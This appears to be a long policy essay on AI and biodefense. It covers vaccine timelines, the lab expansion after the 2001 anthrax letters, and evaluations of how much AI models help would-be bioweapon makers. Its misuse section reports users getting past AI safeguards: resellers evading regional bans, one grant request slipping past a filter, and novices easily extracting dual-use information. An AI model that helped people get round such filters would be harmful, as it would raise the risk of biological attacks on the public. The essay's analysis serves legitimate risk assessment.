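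Regulators could save time by authorizing a vaccine based on immune responses, but they would need to know which response predicts protection, and nobody knows that for a new virus. CEPI says that at the 100-day mark, scientists still could not quickly measure immune responses to Bundibugyo. AI might identify the predictive response sooner, but only after trials have produced the data. Authorizing a vaccine earlier, on weaker evidence, also raises the chance of giving millions of healthy people one that doesn't work or causes harm.

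### Factories and people who decline

Manufacturing was not the main delay for Bundibugyo. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses in two weeks once it had the materials, and had produced about 620,000 doses by the end of November. Health workers could not use the doses outside trials because nobody yet knew whether they worked.

A pandemic would need thousands of times as many. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* reports that CEPI has an agreement with South Korea's Samsung Biologics for access to up to 50 million doses in a future pandemic. At two doses per person, that would protect about 0.3 percent of the world's population. AI may help factories get more from each batch, as GPT-5 did on a tiny scale, but someone has to build the production lines beforehand and pay to keep them ready.

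Some people will also refuse the vaccine. When the US COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023, nearly a fifth of the population had never had a dose. In low-income countries, where the problem was mostly supply, fewer than one in ten people had received a dose by the end of 2021. People might distrust a vaccine that arrived in 100 days more than one that took a year, particularly if officials advertised it as the work of an AI.

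### The case for outpacing threats

Some specialists conclude that speed is nevertheless the best defense available. In *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue that prevention will fail because protein models are already public and nobody can reliably tell from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. They want the United States to design a countermeasure within days of an attack and start producing it within weeks, so that people across the country get it while the outbreak is still small. This would take specialized AI and better data, but also factories on standby, faster emergency approvals and regular full-scale exercises.

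The evidence for individual steps is encouraging. Designers finished Moderna's vaccine in two days, the Serum Institute made trial doses in two weeks, and regulators approved an updated vaccine within nine weeks. If health agencies could work this quickly at every step against a new virus, they would meet the 100-day target.

Kaelber uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species. He expects the near-term danger to come from altered versions of known viruses, because AI cannot yet invent a wholly new one, and preparing for a virus family would help against the altered versions. He also thinks AI tools are on track to produce cures before harms, since so much of the work on them is for medicine.

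A defender that had already stockpiled a broadly protective vaccine would not have to race to develop one after an attack. The stockpile would also help against a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if an attack never came.

The Feldmans concede that defense is behind. An attacker can start from an existing pathogen, while a treatment has to bind to its target, be safe in people and be possible to manufacture at scale. Models can't learn to satisfy all of these requirements from virus sequences alone. The necessary data on toxicity, immune responses and clinical results is scattered, proprietary or missing. CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes a planned platform that would bring many such datasets together, but some of the data will not exist until someone pays for the experiments.

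A hundred days is also a long time in a fast epidemic. If infections double every week and nothing slows them, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so 100 infections would become about 2 million. Each week saved would halve the number infected before vaccination begins, so even small improvements would be valuable. But people would still need masks, cleaner air and other measures that work from the first day.

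Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, also acknowledged in August 2026 that new Bundibugyo vaccines would not be available for the outbreak's earliest phase "even on the most compressed timelines" (*New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses*, 2026). CEPI was therefore spending $4.17 million to find out whether existing Ebola vaccines might offer some protection.

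The case that biodefense spending speeds up a response is strongest when governments fund every step needed to vaccinate a population. Trial networks, spare production lines and sample-sharing agreements would save more time than another improvement in antigen design, and most of them would add little to an attacker's capabilities. Design models and data on immune escape carry more risk of spillover. They are most useful when scientists have no good design to start from, as with an unfamiliar virus or a new drug. A government could fund them for those cases while spending most of its money on the slower steps.

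## The record after 2001: how a biodefense expansion created new risks

The United States has already carried out one large biodefense expansion, after the anthrax letters of 2001. Because it predates modern AI, it mainly shows what happens when a government funds many more laboratories and trains many more people to work in them. By 2008, about 14,000 people at some 400 institutions had clearance to handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Accidents were fairly common, though few people became infected, and there is no known later mass attack using material from these laboratories. But the FBI concluded that a scientist in the Army's biodefense program had sent the 2001 letters.

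### More laboratories and no full count

High-containment laboratories operate at biosafety level 3 or 4. Level 3 is for pathogens that can infect people through the air and may kill them, such as the anthrax bacterium. Level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, and workers there usually wear suits with their own air supply.

According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), only the Army's facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the CDC had level 4 laboratories for most of the previous 50 years. By June 2009 seven were operating, and the total was due to reach 13. Institutions registered with the CDC had 415 level 3 laboratories in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008, with the largest increase at universities. By 2009 every state's public health service had at least one level 3 laboratory.

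By the end of 2008 the CDC had approved 10,365 people for access to "select agents", the government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Agriculture Department had approved another 4,149 by early 2009. The CDC's figure includes guards, maintenance workers and computer staff, so not all of them had the skill to grow a pathogen. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers microbiologist and critic of the expansion quoted in Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, put the totals at 400 institutions and 15,000 people with access.

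Leonard Cole's article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point gives an estimate of only about 700 people before the attacks, which would make the growth twentyfold. But until 2002 the law covered only transfers of select agents between laboratories. Laboratories that kept them without transferring them did not have to register, so some of the apparent newcomers had probably worked with the same pathogens for years. Between 2004 and 2008, when records were better, the number of people approved by the CDC rose by only 24 percent, while the number of registered level 3 laboratories more than tripled. Either the number of laboratories grew much faster than the number of approved people, or some institutions began to list rooms separately that they had once reported as a single laboratory.

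GAO asked 12 federal agencies how many high-containment laboratories the United States had, and none knew or was responsible for finding out. The law regulated possession of select agents but not ownership of laboratories, so a level 3 laboratory that studied only West Nile virus, which was not a select agent, did not have to register. Some owners built laboratories to the level 3 standard in case they needed it later, but used them for less dangerous work. Cole found estimates of level 3 laboratories that ranged from 200 to 1,400, partly because analysts disagreed about whether to count rooms or whole facilities.

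The lack of a count would have mattered in an emergency. Intelligence officials told GAO that after another anthrax attack they would need to identify every laboratory where someone could have prepared the material, including unregistered ones. Britain avoided this problem by requiring new high-containment laboratories to notify a regulator and get its consent or a license before starting work.

American agencies each decided what to build without an assessment of what the country needed. By April 2004, NIH had announced plans for 20 times as much biosafety level 4 space as it had. NIAID's deputy director at the time said he could not tell whether the country needed six times more or 100 times more, according to Scientific American.

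Funding for oversight did not keep up either. The budget of the CDC office that inspected these laboratories fell from $14.2 million in 2004 to $12.1 million in 2008, while its number of inspectors rose only from 25 to 28. The number of registered level 3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49 over the same period. In 2017 testimony to Congress, GAO repeated its findings that no single body oversaw the expansion and no agency knew how many laboratories there were.

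### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, worked at Fort Detrick for 28 years, where he helped develop an anthrax vaccine and produced spores for experiments. When the FBI sent evidence from the letters to his institute, his managers assigned him to analyze it. In 2003 he shared the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees. The FBI did not focus on him as a suspect until 2007. He died of a drug overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and about a week later the FBI named him as the sole culprit.

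Much of the case was circumstantial. GAO lists the main points from the FBI's search warrant application. Ivins could not adequately explain why he had worked late at night in his laboratory around the time of both mailings. He had told a coworker about "paranoid, delusional thoughts", and a few days before the attacks he had sent a friend an email with wording similar to the letters. The FBI also had genetic evidence that the spores in the letters shared several mutations with spores in a flask Ivins kept.

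The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but investigators had not rigorously examined whether the same mutations could have arisen independently in other cultures. The FBI's instructions for preparing comparison samples were also too imprecise to ensure that every laboratory followed the same procedure. The committee judged the link to the flask less conclusive than the Justice Department had stated when it closed the case in 2010.

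These doubts leave the case against Ivins dependent on evidence that no court tested. They do not clear him. The committee did not review the ordinary police evidence and took no position on his guilt.

The committee also could not determine how skilled the attacker had been. Before the FBI named Ivins, some specialists had treated the quality of the powder as a clue to the attacker's identity. Jonathan Tucker wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that the expertise needed to make the powder suggested someone with experience inside biodefense. He may well have been right, but the quality of the powder was not enough to prove it.

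Critics often cite Ivins, although he joined the Army's laboratory in 1980, two decades before the expansion began. If he was guilty, the case shows that a trusted expert in a defensive program can become an attacker, and a larger program employs more such experts. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. GAO pointed out that he would be one rogue insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand scientists and technicians had the opportunity to do the same.

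Managers would probably also struggle to reliably identify the next dangerous insider. A review panel concluded in 2011 that Ivins had a long history of mental illness when he was hired, according to Cole. Yet he was still certified under the Army's personnel reliability program in November 2007, the month he lost access to the Army's high-containment laboratories. The government's biosecurity advisers told it there was little evidence that such programs could identify dangerous insiders.

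### Accidents and unrecorded vials

Cossins's *Dude, Where's My SARS?* reports that American laboratories disclosed 639 accidental releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010, about 91 a year, or less than one for every hundred people cleared to work with them. The laboratories reported few infections and no thefts. An earlier CDC count, cited in CIDRAP's *395 mishaps at US labs risked releasing select agents*, listed 395 possible releases and seven infections. These events included needle sticks and animal bites, which mostly endanger the person involved. The longer study was fairly reassuring for everyone else, as the title of CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* indicates.

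The true numbers are probably higher, because the government relied on laboratories to report their own mistakes. In February 2006, a Texas A&M University worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment after an experiment with a pathogen she was not authorized to handle. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing. Doctors took about two months to identify the disease, and the university did not report it for another year, until a watchdog group found the case by chance in documents it had requested. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university agreed to pay $1 million, the program's largest fine at that time.

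In June 2007, lightning cut off both the main and backup power to the CDC's new level 4 building in Atlanta for about an hour, shutting down the system that keeps air from flowing out of the laboratory. Construction workers had earlier cut a grounding cable without anyone at the CDC noticing. The building was not yet in use.

The Army had trouble keeping track of its pathogens. It suspended most research at Fort Detrick in February 2009 after inspectors found samples that were missing from the database. The commander thought the probability of finding more was "high", according to Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*. Staff then found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, which CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* describes as a 13 percent overage. Most belonged to researchers who had retired or left, and some of the material dated from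 the Korean War. The expansion did not cause this backlog, but staff cannot notice when a vial disappears if they do not know they have it.

Better records would help only up to a point. GAO concluded that completely effective inventory control of biological material is impossible with current technology. Because microbes reproduce, nobody can know exactly how many a laboratory holds, and counting vials may not reveal a theft.

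Some later incidents were just as basic. In 2014 a government scientist found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The next year the Pentagon disclosed that for years an Army laboratory in Utah had sent live anthrax spores to dozens of laboratories that expected dead ones. In 2016 GAO reviewed such shipments and found that the select agent program had no consistent written criteria for dealing with them. GAO again described federal oversight as "fragmented and self-policing".

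### Did biodefense distort research?

In 2005, 758 microbiologists protested to NIH, worried about how the new biodefense money was affecting their field. According to UCSF (2005), they calculated that grants for non-biodefense research on model microbes, which scientists study to learn how microbes work in general, had fallen by 41 percent since 2001. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists, employed by NIH, soon joined the criticism.

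According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, Anthony Fauci answered that the money was new and that much of the research would also protect people from natural diseases, such as pandemic influenza. NIAID, the institute he directed, had figures to support this. Between fiscal 2000 and 2004, its funding for outside research rose by 105 percent for tuberculosis, 40 percent for malaria and 270 percent for Salmonella. Part of the increase came from the doubling of NIH's overall budget.

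NIAID also disputed the 41 percent decline. The signers looked at grants from only four review panels, although as many as 30 handled research on how bacteria function. They also compared five full years with a later period of four years and four months. The shorter period alone would produce a drop of about 13 percent, so it cannot explain most of the decline, but the missing panels might.

But the institute's own grant table partly supports the critics. Between fiscal 2001 and 2005, the number of its research project grants rose by 830 (the 2005 figure is an estimate). Grants outside biodefense also rose, but only by 38, from 3,242 to 3,280, so biodefense received about 95 percent of the increase. Some of the biodefense increase was relabeling, since general microbiology funds had previously paid for work on anthrax and plague.

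For spillover, the number of additional people who learned to work with dangerous pathogens matters more than who lost a grant. NIAID said that the program had attracted experienced researchers from other fields and created training opportunities for young researchers.

The medical products came slowly. In 2002 Fauci set a goal of producing a vaccine and a drug within ten years for each of some two dozen diseases that an attacker might use. Scientific American reported that no company had commercially manufactured any of these products by 2008. A safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic was then close to delivery, and health agencies used it in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related natural disease. Fauci's argument therefore proved right in at least one important case, though only after about two decades.

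### Project Jefferson and the problem of intent

A week before the September 11 attacks, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects on biological weapons. In one of them, Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed. The agency wanted to know whether the American vaccine would work against the strain. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), the spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that the United States had not made the strain, that the plan had passed legal review, and that the government intended to proceed.

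A defender has good reason to want to know this, but an attacker who wanted to defeat the vaccine would also begin by making the strain. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but permits work with pathogens for protective purposes, so the legality of an experiment can depend on why a government does it. Alexander Gorbovsky, an official at Russia's Munitions Agency, said that developing vaccines was allowed but that making a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). His objection was a little awkward because the strain was supposed to have come from Russia, but American officials still had no easy way to prove their intentions to him.

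Jonathan Tucker calls this the "biological security dilemma". Governments cannot see one another's intentions, so they tend to react to what a rival can do. Defensive research in one country can lead others to begin similar work, which may later become offensive. The United States had made suspicion more likely by leaving all three projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange. Tucker thought that if Iran had conducted the same projects in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty.

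Clarke said that secrecy kept useful information from hostile countries. But when a reporter asked whether the newspaper's disclosures had done any harm, she said she did not think they had damaged the program. The government could probably have declared the projects' existence and purpose without giving much away.

*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease. Klotz and Sylvester (2009), in *Biohazard*, suspect that the whole race to develop countermeasures had a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, but no public evidence shows that a particular country started a weapons program after 2001 because of American biodefense. Such evidence would be hard to find even if it existed, since a government with an illegal program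 would keep its reasons secret.

An AI biodefense program could raise the same suspicions. A foreign inspector who found a model that predicts immune escape could not tell from the software whether a vaccine maker or a weapons program had ordered it.

### How reassuring is the absence of another attack?

In 2007 Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress that the growth in laboratories and the lack of oversight had put the country at "greater risk" of an epidemic. About ten years after the 2001 anthrax letters, Cole called it "overwrought" to claim that the expansion had made the United States less safe overall. Cole's view has held up better since then, because many more people had access to dangerous pathogens and no second attack came.

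But 25 years is a short time to measure something so rare. Suppose insiders attacked at random, once every 25 years on average. The chance of seeing no attack in 25 years would be *e*⁻¹, or 37 percent. If they attacked once every ten years, it would still be 8 percent. The record makes frequent attacks unlikely, but it is compatible with a rate that would be far too high if the pathogen could start a pandemic, unlike anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person.

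The rules that Congress tightened after 2001 may also have prevented some harm, but nobody knows, because GAO found no evaluation of whether the new controls on insiders worked.

### Laboratories and model files

Laboratory access grew slowly compared with how quickly software spreads, because every new worker with access to select agents needed an FBI background check, training and somewhere to work. Officials could stop clearing new workers if they decided they had cleared too many, but nobody can stop an open-weight model from spreading once it is public.

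This makes the quiet years after 2001 less reassuring. The government had checked the people in its laboratories, and most of them had careers to lose, but nobody checks the people who download a public file. However, the file cannot infect anyone, and a person with a biological design tool still has to find the pathogen, equipment and decades of experience that Ivins already had at his workplace. An open model therefore reaches far more people than a laboratory does but gives each of them much less capability. The laboratory record cannot show which effect is larger, because it covers only people who had access to a laboratory.

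Managed access lets defenders monitor the use of an AI model in a way they cannot monitor the use of a pathogen. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can record each request and look for suspicious patterns. A laboratory can record who entered a room, but not what someone later did with the contents of a vial. Someone still has to read such logs. The FBI eventually emphasized Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, but it took about six years to focus on him.

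A thief can take a copy of a pathogen or a model file and leave the original in place, so an inventory of vials or a list of the computers where a model is stored is poor protection against this kind of theft. The developer of a restricted model would have to watch for unusual copying as well as unusual requests.

Automated laboratories are easier to supervise than model files because they are physical places that officials can count and inspect, and their software can record every experiment. But a customer might order experiments remotely without ever meeting the staff, which is a new difficulty. After 2001, the United States built its laboratories first and never obtained a full count. A new program could require each automated laboratory to register before receiving any money, whatever organisms it planned to use. Registering only laboratories that work with listed dangerous pathogens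 would again leave the count incomplete, because a laboratory that starts with harmless microbes can change what it works on later.

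## Tests of misuse potential: what AI adds for an attacker

Wide public access to AI models is dangerous only if the models help people do harm they could not otherwise have done. Researchers have looked for this uplift by giving models virology exams, comparing people working with and without AI, and testing AI designs in the laboratory. The best models now score far above virologists on a difficult exam. But in a large laboratory trial in 2025, beginners with AI completed the main tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

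### Wider access and higher expert capability

General models such as chatbots could increase the number of potential attackers by letting more people do what specialists can already do. Biological design tools could make the worst possible attack worse, because they could give specialists capabilities that nobody had before.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for each effect. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the safety report released with a new model), a model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the few leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

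Public spending after an outbreak would probably increase experts' capabilities the most. AI companies will improve their general models anyway, so public money would make more difference to design tools and laboratory data on dangerous viruses, which mostly help experts.

Most design tools are not much use to a beginner. A Transformer writer with a doctorate in neuroscience got lost when she looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). AI agents may change this by running the tools for their users. Richard Moulange, the policy researcher who gave one of the higher pandemic estimates, told Transformer he expects agents to be able to do so within a few years. A design tool that a government funded for experts could then be useful to beginners too.

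### An exam for virologists

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, and its collaborators introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its 279 questions are about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory, and 172 of them include images. For each question, the test-taker must pick out every true statement from several. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists.

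Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in September 2026, according to Anthropic. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 57 percent in April, so most of the improvement since o3 came before the summer.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose a question has five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). A model that judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time gets the whole question right 59 percent of the time. The gap on individual statements is still big, since the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

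The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague as they would in real life. Every question describes its problem clearly, whereas a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the exam, describes it as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Forecasters who raised their risk estimates because of this exam were therefore relying on a test of only one of the things an attacker needs.

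Longer tests have different problems. Anthropic gives its models two tasks that involve planning how to acquire a pathogen, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Mythos 5 scored only 0.77 on one of the tasks, slightly below two earlier models, because its shorter answers often left out small steps the graders rewarded. Anthropic did not think these omissions made the model less dangerous.

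### Beginners at a computer

People may not be able to use the information a model contains. In one of the first controlled studies, which RAND published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan hypothetical biological attacks. Some teams had a chatbot and others had only the internet, and expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. This result is reassuring about the chatbots of 2023, but today's models are much more capable.

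Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI had a large effect on work done entirely at a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight tests, including the virology exam. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken.

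The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. If a model already beats the experts on an exam, a beginner can beat them by copying its answers, so the study partly measured whether people trusted the model. The study's results on the written and multiple-choice questions came from only ten people, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and worked on programming tasks.

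Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite safeguards. The models were from 2025, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has since added stronger filters.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Without being taught any laboratory techniques, the participants attempted five tasks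 that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, which worked without AI. AI seemed to help more with partial progress. In the AI group, 69 percent managed to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

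Combining results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the success rate.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6 percent did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is too weak to show that they gave no help.

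A real attacker would have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps, which the participants did not have to do. But an attacker could also work for more than eight weeks and might be better at using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial, and its members would presumably welcome a reassuring result. However, the researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

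### Scientists with AI

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about beginners. AI companies have run several trials with trained scientists, but these had few participants.

In an April 2026 trial, participants used Claude Mythos Preview to write a virology protocol. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete one. But people using the even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so some of the difference between models may be chance.

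The strongest sign that AI can replace rare expertise came from a defensive task. In June, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan, using Mythos 5, how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored every pair with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

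When the company repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. With five or six pairs, one unusually good biologist can change the result. No pair worked without AI, so the graders' estimate of the time saved is a guess. Still, both exercises suggest that a biologist with AI can do respectable work in a neighboring field, which is what a short-staffed government would want after an outbreak.

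Anthropic also asked five three-person teams to use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The exercise had no comparison group. The company's June trial did have one, but it concerned chemical weapons, and only three of its ten chemists worked without AI.

Based on this evidence, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed its lower threshold, though it says it cannot be sure. It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts, but it rarely produced original ideas and often went along with bad plans. In September, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves experts time and fills gaps in their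 knowledge of nearby fields. An attacker's own skill still matters a great deal, because Anthropic noted that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward.

Outside testers reached a similar conclusion about an OpenAI model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks but still needed human judgment. Anthropic used stronger language in August to explain why it restricts its public model, warning in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

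Anthropic is judging its own product, though it hires outside experts to help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, highlights Anthropic's heavy reliance on labor-intensive evaluations. These are hard to run on a large scale, which helps explain the small samples.

### Viruses designed by AI

The clearest dual-use result so far came from a biological foundation model. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of 302 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted the natural virus on which the researchers had based the designs, and a mixture of the new viruses could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

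This could be valuable in medicine. Doctors sometimes treat infections with bacteriophages when antibiotics no longer work, but bacteria can become resistant to the phages too. A model that quickly supplies new versions of the phages could keep the treatment effective.

The experiment also showed that AI can design a whole viral genome that works. A 5 percent success rate is usable if a laboratory can test hundreds of designs. But the natural virus has only 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of genetic code, while the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters. Researchers can also grow bacteria overnight and see at once whether a virus kills them, whereas finding out how a new virus would behave in people is far harder. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The researchers were experts with a good laboratory, so their result is evidence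 that AI can make experts more capable, but not that it lets more people do this work.

A government that wanted vaccines against future variants would have good reason to pay for data on human viruses and many more laboratory tests, both of which Evo lacked. Defensive spending could therefore remove some of the current obstacles to going from designing bacteriophages to designing human pathogens.

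General models are learning to do some design work as well. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has a test in which people or models study measurements of some RNA sequences, predict the scores of others and design better ones. Mythos 5 beat more than 90 percent of the 57 human participants at prediction, and its best design was better than any of theirs. In another test, it was better than a basic use of ESM-2, a specialized protein model, at predicting which altered versions of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble correctly. Anthropic considers such skills necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents. As general models gain these skills, some of the capability a government might fund will probably arrive through commercial chatbots anyway.

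### Tacit knowledge

Experts disagree about how far written advice can replace tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill. If lacking that skill is a strong barrier, a model can pass every virology exam without helping many beginners make a virus.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three 2024 models about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon because they can put the elements of a successful technical project into words.

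But keeping cells alive for weeks is different from making an explosive, and a beginner may not be able to follow even accurate instructions. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to make biological weapons. Most participants in Active Site's trial also failed, even with unfiltered AI and a laboratory equipped for them. Specialists at the Livermore workshop also thought this practical barrier would mostly remain.

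But the trial supports the tacit-knowledge argument less than its headline result suggests. Keeping cells alive requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether they look healthy, which scientists usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55 percent of the people who had only the internet kept their cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may already teach some of this tacit knowledge.

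Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA. This task also requires manual skill, but participants had particular trouble choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave them wrong answers. Those choices depend on ordinary technical knowledge, which AI has improved at since 2025. A newer model could therefore raise the success rate even if participants' manual skills stayed the same.

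Jasper Götting, who helped create the virology exam at SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that models score highly because they can hold many scattered facts at once. People need years of experience to connect those facts, he said, which may be why they call some knowledge tacit. This explanation seems plausible for diagnosing why an experiment failed, but less convincing for learning to handle cells without contaminating them.

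Tacit knowledge is therefore probably a real barrier, though its size varies from task to task. Automated laboratories could lower it further by doing the physical work, although many experiments are still too complicated to automate fully. If public money made such laboratories cheap and common, that could widen access more than another improvement in chatbots would.

### Five cases from a commercial service

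Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company believes it is the first to publish such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

In one case, a platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a mosquito-borne virus could become more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later used less restrictive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

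A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to two of the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In a third case, a customer of another unauthorized reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The filter did not stop it because the application focused on weakening the virus.

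The other two cases involved venoms and toxins that might lead to new medicines. Claude helped with most of this work because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national program. Such secrecy is suspicious, but scientists also hide their work from competitors.

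Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's report before publication, saw in it "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Anthropic's published evidence does not establish that the scientists were developing weapons. Foreign governments had the same difficulty establishing whether Project Jefferson was weapons development.

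The cases show that working scientists want these models enough to evade bans and disguise their identities, but not how much the scientists gained, because nobody knows what they would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that it should offer its most powerful biology capabilities only to vetted users, a policy it had already begun to adopt.

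A biodefense boom would make such cases harder to judge. Many more laboratories would apply for funding to study how viruses spread and evade immunity, and many would use AI to write the applications. A filter that screens only the text could not identify which applications had a defensive purpose.

### How much help would come from public money

No test has followed anyone through a complete attack. Researchers test the steps separately, and the results are hard to combine. Suppose an attack requires six steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, so the whole plan succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. If AI raised the chance at every step to 60 percent, the total would triple to 4.7 percent. If AI made one step certain and did nothing for the others, the total would only double. A little help at every step can therefore matter more than a large gain on a test of one step. But if AI cannot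 help with one nearly impossible step, the overall chance stays low.

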